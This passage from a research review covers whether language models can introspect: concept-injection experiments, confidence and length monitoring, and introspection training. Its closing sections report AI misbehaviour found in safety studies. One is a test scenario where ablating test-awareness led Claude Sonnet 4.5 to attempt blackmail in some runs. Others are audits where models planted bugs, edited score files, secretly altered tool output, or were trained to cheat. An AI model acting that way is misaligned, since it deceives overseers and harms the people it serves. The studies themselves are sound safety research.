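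They also used the logit lens, which can show a shift even when "yes" remains unlikely. On the control questions, injection mostly left the odds of "yes" unchanged or lowered them. On the question about injected thoughts, injection raised the odds, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no". If injection merely made these models less certain, the odds should have risen on the control questions too.

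Questions that resemble the one about injection are a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half the trials. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen claimed to feel its hands 29% of the time after a concept injection. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate for injected thoughts was higher than either figure, but some of those detections probably reflect the same tendency to accept odd claims.

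In another control, Qwen read a conversation between a researcher and a different model and was asked whether that model had received an injection. The conversation gave no evidence either way. When the researchers injected a concept into Qwen itself, it answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself for many of the injection layers.

At some early layers, Qwen said "yes" more often about itself than about another model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but they later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, its detection rate dropped too. With a short prompt about another model, the difference shrank but often didn't disappear.

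### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect injections but mostly guess at their content. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50. At their best layers, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, peaking at 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

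Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the injected concept's content would make mistakes related to that concept, whereas these look like default answers.

However, the grading rules make related mistakes hard to see. The grader had to accept any guess in the same general area of meaning, such as "weather" for lightning, so the guesses marked wrong were unrelated almost by definition. The "apple" guesses show that the models often fall back on a default, but they don't rule out that the models sometimes have a rough idea of the concept.

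Two other experiments give better evidence that detection and naming are separate. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." before it is asked the question. The researchers replaced this reply with the concept word, such as "Bread." Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, whereas its largest increase in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Without an injection, the word never led either model to claim that it had detected one.

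In the other experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed. For injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often, as we would expect if steering produced the correct names. But for injections at layers 20 to 40, where detection worked best, it mentioned the concept about as often as before. Steering during the reply therefore can't explain all of the correct names.

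Qwen's wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, while its correct answers took from 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen may give a default answer unless the injection gradually pushes it towards the concept. But the same delay would appear if Qwen needed more time to identify the concept.

#### Asking about the wrong concept

*Introspection or entropy?* includes a test that doesn't require models to name the injected concept. The author injected either a concept such as "oceans" or an unrelated one such as "masquerades", then asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. This result fits both a general push towards answering "yes" and anomaly detection.

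A member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected in the comments that the injection had continued while the models answered, which adds a lot of noise. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection earlier, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could still pick out some of the concepts from a list. Lederman and Mahowald find this result striking but point out that it shows only that some effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them.

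#### A failed replication

An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials with an injection. The model never gave a coherent reply in which it both claimed to detect an injection and named the right concept. It also gave no false alarms in 80 control trials.

The failed attempt may have differed from Lederman and Mahowald's results on the same model because it made its injections at different layers. It mainly used layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through, because Claude had done best at a similar depth. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama at layer 30, and at layer 80 they found correct names in only 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, so getting none is not very surprising.

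The failed attempt also used only two concepts and a reduced-precision version of the model. Its result shows that the ability is easy to miss in Llama, but not that Llama lacks it.

### Tampering or a strange prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state is unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model that can detect only that something is unusual will seem to detect injections. Singh and colleagues separated detecting an injection from detecting something unusual by adding a "gaslight" condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but the researchers do not alter its hidden states.

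The models first chose between reporting an injected thought and reporting nothing unusual. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair share of injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But they also reported injected thoughts on many of the gaslight trials.

The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did about as well as guessing and chose the injection option too often. Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also did fairly well with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in any condition, so there was no apparent detection ability to explain.

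With only two options, a wrong answer on a gaslight trial is understandable, because the prompt had put a concept into the model's state and "injected thought" may have been the better description of the two. The results with three options are more damaging, because a model could have identified the gaslight trials just by reading the prompt, which contained the instruction to be obsessed.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment is not enough to show that a model monitors its hidden states. They don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from, and they think developers could probably train models to tell the two conditions apart.

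Models do not seem to report an injection every time something strange happens. When "Bread." appeared in place of "Ok.", neither model Lederman and Mahowald tested claimed an injection on that basis alone. An instruction to be obsessed with bread may resemble an injection more closely because it probably changes much more of the later processing than one stray word does.

### Locating a change and judging its strength

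Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B for that sentence's number. A push towards answering "yes" can't help a model with this task. The researchers repeated each trial with the injection in every position, so the model could not gain an advantage on average from the sentences' wording or a preference for certain numbers. Its accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing.

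The researchers also injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel out any preference for one sentence. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the difference in strength was larger.

The same model's yes-or-no answers showed no sign of detection, so a failure on Lindsey's question doesn't rule out other kinds of sensitivity to an injection. However, the ability was limited to injections in the early layers, and accuracy on both tasks fell to chance for later ones. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs several more layers to process the signal before its normal computation dampens it.

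Rubin and colleagues questioned how impressive it is to locate an injection. They followed OLMo 3 32B through its training on a nine-sentence version of the task. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

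The information was therefore easy to extract long before the model could report it. In untrained networks, a probe could still read the trace 256 tokens after the list, with 21.5% accuracy compared with about 11% without an injection. Rubin and colleagues conclude that location may be unusually easy to report, and that a model that can report it may still be unable to explain its reasoning accurately.

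Their paper also describes work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who used random noise and dropout instead of concepts. Dropout sets some of the numbers in a model's hidden states to zero. OLMo models learned to locate these changes during pretraining, before any training to act as assistants. Noise has no meaning for a model to recognise or talk about, so anomaly detection is the most natural explanation.

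### The components that produce a report

Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that turn an injection into an answer. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or made no change. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not react to its own text.

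| Model | Correct location after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the results varied greatly with the labels. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary tests, so the success rates would be lower for concepts in general.

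Researchers used activation patching to identify two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which token it names. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a normal run, the model often answered "none" even if the router heads still had the location.

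The researchers then combined outputs from two different runs. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another. Qwen3-4B named the router heads' token on 38% of trials and the gate heads' token on 3%. The other two models behaved similarly. A general push towards some answer would not produce this difference between the two types of head.

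#### Which disturbances the heads detect

The results also count against the simplest kind of anomaly detector, which would respond to any sufficiently large disturbance. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models located them at a rate below chance. The models also did poorly when the concept word appeared in the text without an injection.

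The reason seems to lie partly in how attention works. A head scores each position by comparing its query vector $q$ with that position's key vector $k$. If an injection changes the key by $\Delta k$ and the query stays the same, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \frac{q \cdot \Delta k}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\Delta k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between $q$ and $\Delta k$. A large change will have no effect if it is at right angles to the query. The researchers compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The main change to the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, while the query's response to it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. Alignment with the query thus made more difference than size.

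OLMo must be less selective. Half of the injections in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues were random vectors, and to score 89.6% overall, the model must have located at least 79% of the random ones. The vectors were four times as large as a typical hidden state and were injected at the first layer, so perhaps a strong enough disturbance is noticeable in any direction.

Macar and colleagues, who increased detection in Gemma3-27B by removing a direction associated with refusals, also found a two-stage mechanism. As Zou and colleagues describe it, "evidence carrier" features respond to the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer unless it recognises a name. The mechanism in Gemma could explain why a model sometimes denies an injection despite having internal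 evidence of it, since weak evidence might not fully suppress the gate features.

Macar and colleagues studied features from a separately trained approximation of parts of the model, which may not match the original computation exactly. Zou and colleagues studied the models' own attention heads, but they used only models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested each one at a single injection layer and strength.

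The ability to locate a change may also develop separately from the ability to say whether one has occurred. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo's base model could already locate changes. They note that Macar and colleagues saw yes-or-no detection emerge later, during training on preferences between replies.

These mechanisms make it harder to dismiss the reports as side effects of steering, because they connect the altered state to the answer by a route inside the model that researchers can block or redirect. But a model that only detected an anomaly would need such a route too. Neither mechanism shows that the model represents the concept as something in its own state, which is the evidence Singh and colleagues want.

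### A control that would separate the explanations

The gaslight condition would be more informative if researchers combined it with injection. Half of the prompts would contain the strange instruction, and the researchers would inject a concept into half of each group. Reading the prompt would then give the model no clue about whether an injection had taken place. The researchers would stop the injection before asking about it, then fit the odds of "yes" with

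$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = -b + s_{\text{inj}}\,I + s_{\text{text}}\,T$$

As before, $b$ is the default reluctance to say "yes". $I$ is 1 on trials with an injection and $T$ is 1 on trials with the strange instruction, and each is 0 otherwise. If the model is an anomaly detector, both $s_{\text{inj}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$ should be positive. If it recognises the injection itself, only $s_{\text{inj}}$ should be positive.

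A general push would also make $s_{\text{inj}}$ positive, but its effect should be just as large on unrelated questions with a similar default answer. Researchers could check whether the model recognises the content by asking about the injected concept on some trials and a different concept on others. None of the experiments described above combines all of these controls.

A model could still pass the test by following a simple rule, like the one Singh and colleagues describe for unusually large hidden states, so researchers would also need to find out what the relevant components respond to.

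### Shiller's review

Shiller published a review of this research on 4 December 2026, about a year after the first concept injection results. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how accurate reports relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much he could explain without introspection. He found that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and concluded that they "generally undermine the case" for introspection.

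This conclusion depends partly on how likely one thought introspection was before seeing the results. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection by default, so a simpler explanation is preferable when it accounts for the results about as well. Someone who already thought introspection likely might see the same mixed results as signs of a weak ability. The experiments on location and the work on attention heads offer some support for that view, but they are mostly evidence that models are sensitive to a disturbance.

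Shiller does not think the matter is settled. The models most likely to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outsiders cannot alter or examine their hidden states. Since open models can behave in similar ways for reasons other than introspection, he argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. Only Anthropic could run the combined test on Claude.

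## Whether models can monitor their own confidence and length, and what training adds

Outsiders cannot alter the hidden states of the leading commercial models, but they can test whether the models act on internal signals. Acting on these signals matters because a model working alone on a long task has to judge when it is likely to be wrong and how much it has left to write, neither of which requires it to describe its hidden states.

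### Answering or handing over

Psychologists test whether animals can sense their own uncertainty by letting them skip difficult trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for language models. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a series of hard questions and either answers each one itself or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. The prompt shows how the teammate did on similar questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy $q$. If $p$ is the chance that the model's own answer would be right, it should answer when

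$$p > q$$

The game never asks for a statement of confidence, so the model can't succeed by copying how people express doubt.

Ackerman first gave each model all the questions without a teammate. He could then check whether, in the game, it kept the questions it had got right and handed over the others. A model could do this to some extent without any internal signal, because some questions look hard to everyone. He therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that other variables explain. Let $c$ be whether the model was right in the first test, $d$ whether it chose to answer in the game, and $s$ a surface feature such as the question's length. With one such feature, the partial correlation is

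$$r_{cd \cdot s} = \frac{r_{cd} - r_{cs}\,r_{ds}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cs}^2)(1 - r_{ds}^2)}}$$

For example, suppose $c$ and $d$ correlate at 0.3, but each correlates at −0.5 with length. The partial correlation is then only 0.07, so nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge would come from avoiding long questions.

Ackerman tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Many of the partial correlations were significantly above zero, but the highest was 0.3, and few models did well on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

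Being right in the first test is a noisy stand-in for confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer options in the first test:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The relationship between entropy and the decision to delegate reached a strength of nearly 0.5 in the best model. A model can't access these probabilities while it decides, so Ackerman suggests that it uses an earlier internal signal related to them.

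#### Results by model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone. Its advantage was 5.4 percentage points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. GPT-5, tested without reasoning, did poorly, perhaps because it answered questions itself instead of delegating them. The four OpenAI models almost always showed a significant bias towards answering, and some models tended not to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. The project's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often.

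Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in Lindsey's injection experiments, also did poorly. When it was free to explain its decisions, its explanations often contradicted each other. So a model that can sometimes detect an injected concept may not be good at using its own uncertainty.

Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions that were easier for the models.

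In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked it to choose another, without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt has changed, so he measured this rate $n$ with a prompt that said the earlier response had been lost. If a model changes its answer at rate $m$ in the game, its score is

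$$\frac{m - n}{1 - n}$$

The best models scored about one half. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had success on both question sets that random choice, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain. The OpenAI models were thus among the best at anticipating their own answers, even though they were reluctant to delegate.

None of this fully establishes privileged access. For some models, Ackerman's controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. But another model reading the same questions might detect subtler signs of difficulty. A stricter test would have the other model predict which questions the first would get wrong.

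### When a guess is a trained habit

The leading models of late 2026 differ enormously in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs on new models. It includes what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

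Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy but guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest guessing rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%.

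It would be surprising if that small model understood the limits of its knowledge better than GPT-6.2 Astra. A low guessing rate may simply mean that a model declines most questions. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines half of them at random, it gets 25 right and 25 wrong. Its guessing rate is then 33%, because it answered 25 of the 75 questions it didn't get right. A model that always answers has a rate of 100%, even if it knows exactly which questions it can't answer correctly.

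Training can produce either habit. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer costs $k$, and declining earns nothing. The expected reward for answering is

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

which is positive when $p > k/(1+k)$. If wrong answers cost nothing, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, it should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Two models with the same sense of their own confidence can therefore have very different guessing rates.

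Changes between successive models give better evidence than a single rate. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (The Decoder) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's guessing rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Yet their accuracy was nearly the same, at 55% and 56% in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. The models failed to answer about 45% of the questions correctly, so the drop means that roughly 17% of all questions changed from wrong answers to refusals or partial answers.

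If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been declining at random, it would have given up more right answers than wrong ones, because right answers were more common. Its accuracy should then have fallen by more than 17 points, but it fell by one. So it was probably declining selectively, although it may also have known more facts, which would have hidden some of the loss. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar change in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its guessing rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. The 51% isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy between the two measurements.

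These changes don't show whether the older models already had the signal and didn't use it, or whether later training created it. Researchers could learn more by making a model answer the questions it had declined. If it did much worse on those than on the ones it had originally answered, it would have some ability to tell the two groups apart, however often it guesses.

### An estimate of the tokens left to write

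Length is easier to check than confidence, because the right answer is known once the model stops. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether hidden states contain an estimate of how much a model still has to write. If a response ends at token $T$, then at token $t$ the remaining length is

$$r_t = T - t$$

They fitted a linear probe to predict $r_t$ from the hidden states of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probe with two baselines. One always guesses the median, and the other is a countdown that estimates the total length before the response begins and subtracts one for each token generated. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

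| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Trivia | Long reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 70.2 | 151.2 | 61.1 | 187.8 |
| Count down from an initial estimate | 44.0 | 123.3 | 60.9 | 129.1 |
| Probe at every token | 36.6 | 109.9 | 50.1 | 131.5 |

The initial estimate was already informative. On the school maths problems, a probe on the prompt's last token had an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for guessing the median. The prompt's length and wording alone could explain about half of this improvement. Sampling also limits how accurate such an estimate can be. When the researchers generated ten responses to the same problem, each differed from the median of the others by about 35 tokens on average.

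The probe at every token did better than the countdown in most of the tests, so the hidden states gain some information about length as the model writes. But the average error was 37 to 132 tokens, which is far from an exact count. The researchers excluded responses that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, including about a third of the responses to the long reasoning problems. The results therefore don't show whether a model can judge how much remains of a task lasting many thousands of tokens.

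#### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to reconsider something. Merzouk and colleagues looked at all 55 times Qwen3-4B wrote it in its answers to the school maths problems. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other responses.

The probe's estimate may rise because the model has registered that more work is needed, which is the natural interpretation. It may instead rise only because the probe has learned to associate "Wait" with long responses, as the researchers acknowledge. Inserting "Wait" at random would not settle the question, because doing so is known to make models write more.

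Steering gives some causal evidence. Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B while it solved the same kind of problem. Its responses averaged 227 tokens without steering, 283 when steered to be longer, and 155 when steered to be shorter. The researchers didn't try random directions of the same size, and the effect was inconsistent at the two earlier layers they tested. So the direction can affect length, but the model may not use it without steering.

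The researchers measured what they could read from the model and did not test what it could report. Even after training, the models that Binder and colleagues studied couldn't predict the length of their replies. Those were different models, but a model may well have a rough estimate of length that it cannot report.

### Training a model to notice and control its length

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tried to improve both a model's knowledge of its length and its use of that knowledge. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on requests for texts of a set number of words. For a target of $c$ words and a response of $L$ words, the reward was

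$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

The researchers also showed the models their own responses, asked how many words each contained, and trained them on the correct counts. Even a response that missed its target length could therefore provide a correct example for counting.

On one benchmark of length instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 53.8 to 70.9 out of 100 with the reward alone, and to 80.6 with the counting task added. But the counting task alone hardly changed how well models followed instructions. Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. Across all four models, training on the counting task and then with the reward led to scores an average of 3.9 points higher than training with the reward alone.

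So training a model to state the length of a finished text doesn't by itself teach it when to stop, but it seems to give the model something that further training can use.

Zhang and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-7B for response length. At the first token of a response, the planned length was readable only from around layer 10. At the last token, the accumulated length was readable from layer 2. Their method gave the strongest correlations at both tokens, which they take as evidence that the model had internalised the concept of length.

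Both results have simpler explanations. The last token's position is closely related to the length of the response, so an early layer could supply that length without any counting, as with the repeated apples. If the prompt requested a length, the probe at the first token could be reading that request. A model that follows requests more closely would then have a higher correlation even if its hidden states were no more informative than before.

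### Counts supplied from outside

A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software count the tokens and insert the total into the model's context. Xiao and colleagues found that this helped the models they tested keep to a set length.

Other ways of supplying length information work less well. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with PositionID, which includes word counts in the training examples, and Ruler, which uses special tokens for ranges of length. Both reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same benchmark from 53.8 to about 32. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses reduced it to 30, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop, not the length information.

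A model that stays within its token budget with the help of an inserted count can read and use that count, but this doesn't show that it has a count of its own. An accurate answer about the remaining tokens would fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model could copy or calculate the number from its context. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precise underestimates of its remaining tokens are hard to interpret for the same reason. We can't tell whether they reflect an internal estimate without knowing whether any software had given the model a count, and how recently.

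In practice, the outside count is usually better. It is exact, takes little compute, and uses the right tokenizer if the developer has set it up properly. But it covers only the tokens used so far and the size of the budget. The model still has to judge whether the rest of the task will fit, and a rough internal estimate of the remaining length might help.

### What introspection training teaches

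Training can greatly improve models' reports about their hidden states. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to give that sentence's number. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on concepts kept out of training rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, averaged over layers and injection strengths. The larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

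Hahami and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task that the training did not include. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so the trained model was barely better than chance on average, though they describe the result as generalisation. The accuracy before training is also strange, because a model with no information should get about half of the pairs right.

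The evidence of transfer is better at particular settings. Before training, the smallest model never exceeded 49.9% on the second question. After training, it reached 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, but its average stayed near 50%, so it must have done worse than chance at some other settings. It seems to have learned something useful for the new question, but not how to judge an injection's strength reliably.

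The kind of training example mattered too. When the researchers trained the smallest model on random noise instead of concepts, it reached only 14.9% on the original task. Training with injections at a single layer gave 28.2%, less than half its score when the layer varied. The model may learn a narrow detector unless its training examples cover different cases.

It is unclear whether this training reveals an ability or creates one, a question Garcia's repair of counting also raised. Rubin and colleagues found that an injection leaves a trace even in an untrained network, so fine-tuning might work much like fitting a probe, except that the probe ends up inside the model. If so, the trained model's reports would still depend on its hidden states and not just on learned text, but the model would not have been monitoring those states before training.

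#### Transfer to untrained questions

The best evidence of transfer comes from the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported how much weight they gave to the features of a condo or a refrigerator. Singh and colleagues describe a further result about choices the models had not been fine-tuned on. Training on accurate reports about other choices also made the models better at describing their own preferences in these areas. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

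The researchers had not put these preferences into the models, so the models couldn't have picked up a description of them during the experiment. But because the preferences are stable, unlike passing states, a model might describe them accurately from general knowledge about itself, without access to the computation behind a particular choice.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a method for training models to report behaviours they learned in earlier fine-tuning. It similarly leaves for further work the question of whether this training produces introspection in the strict sense.

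#### Better access or a learned answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily a learned answer can look like self-knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its reply to each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. The model then became better at predicting its first word, though it had never been trained to make that prediction. It seems to have learned to associate each question with a word and used that association for both tasks, so it didn't need to examine its own states or simulate its reply separately.

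Changing a model's state after training helps test whether its report depends on that state or comes from a stored answer. Only a report that depends on the current state should change with it. Binder and colleagues did something like this by retraining a model's behaviour without retraining its predictions. In their work on injected states, Zou and colleagues kept the visible text fixed while altering the hidden states, so a rule that depends only on the text can't explain the difference in reports.

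Token counts allow a simple version of this check. A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, but researchers can bypass it and give the model the same characters in smaller pieces. Suppose they train GPT-4o to report its token counts and it learns to output 16 for the fox sentence. They could then split some of the words further, so that the sentence takes 20 tokens. A model that had memorised the usual count for such a sentence would still output 16. If it output 20, its answer would depend on the tokens it had received, but this wouldn't show that it represented the count as a fact about itself.

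### What models can monitor now

Confidence is the most promising thing for a model to monitor. Even a rough signal can help it decide when to look something up, ask a person or pass a question to another model. Some models delegate too much and others too little, so the developer would have to set the confidence threshold separately for each model and check it under realistic conditions. In Ackerman's game, models changed their original answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so a threshold that works in a short test may fail in a long conversation.

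To manage length, developers can already combine an exact software count with the model's judgement of what remains to be done. The probes suggest that small models have some information to base that judgement on, but their errors are too large for tasks with a tight limit.

Monitoring for internal faults is much less developed. Hahami and colleagues hope that a trained model could warn users about abnormal states or deceptive reasoning. So far, their models have learned to locate changes that researchers made deliberately, when told that one of the sentences contained such a change. A useful monitor would also have to avoid false alarms when nothing was wrong, which this task never requires. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the ability would carry over to naturally arising problems, such as an internal conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt.

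## What the gaps mean for inspecting models from outside

People who inspect a model can't rely on its answers alone, because it can miscount a list of apples even when a probe finds the right number in its hidden states. If they rely only on probes, they may credit the model with knowledge that doesn't affect what it does.

Many inspectors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

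### Asking, probing, reading and intervening

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open | Why a negative result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The model can produce the answer | Whether the answer depends on the state it describes | Training may discourage the answer |
| Fitting a probe | The hidden state contains the fact, or something that varies with it | Whether the model uses it | A linear function may be unable to read it |
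| Reading with a lens | The hidden state favours a certain word | Whether that word affects the model's behaviour | The fact may have no one-token name, or the task may not call for it |
| Intervening | Changing the state changes the behaviour | Whether the change affected anything else | Other parts of the model may carry the same fact |

An inspector may suspect that a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues examined such a case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. This gives the model a reason and a means to blackmail the executive, but it didn't try to in any of 180 runs.

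The model's written output is the easiest evidence to get. In 71% of runs, its reasoning stated that the scenario was a test. For the other runs, the inspector could ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test. But the question may prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't connected before, and a deceptive model may lie (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

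To fit a probe, the inspector could collect hidden states from known tests and ordinary conversations and look for a direction that separates them. But tests tend to be tidier and more dramatic, so the probe might detect those differences even if the model didn't represent being tested. The inspector could avoid this problem by adding "this is a test" to half of a set of otherwise identical prompts, but the probe might then detect only the added words.

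The J-lens ranked "fake" and "fictional" high early in the prompt, before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The model seems to have registered both the opportunity for blackmail and the artificial setting, but these rankings don't show that either affected its decision.

The researchers therefore intervened. They took about 30 tokens related to testing and fiction and removed their J-lens directions from the hidden states. For a single direction $v$, this means

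$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

After removal of the directions that make the model likely to call the scenario a test, the share of runs in which it did so fell from 71% to 3%. That drop is partly expected, given how the directions were defined, but attempts at blackmail also rose, from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Suspicion of a test was apparently one reason for the model's good behaviour, though not the main one, since the model still refused in the large majority of runs and gave ethical reasons. Confirming that suspicion mattered would also require measuring how often the model attempts blackmail after the removal of equally many unrelated directions.

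### What the J-lens audits found

The same researchers used the lens on other Claude models and on two models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave.

| Model | Situation | Words under the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results without mentioning them | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug, then planted one | "panic", "fake" |
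| Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Secretly replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value | "hiding", "secret" |
| Model trained to cheat on coding tasks | Received ordinary coding requests | "fake", "secretly", "trick" |
| Model trained to exploit biases in its reward system | Received ordinary requests | "reward", "bias" |

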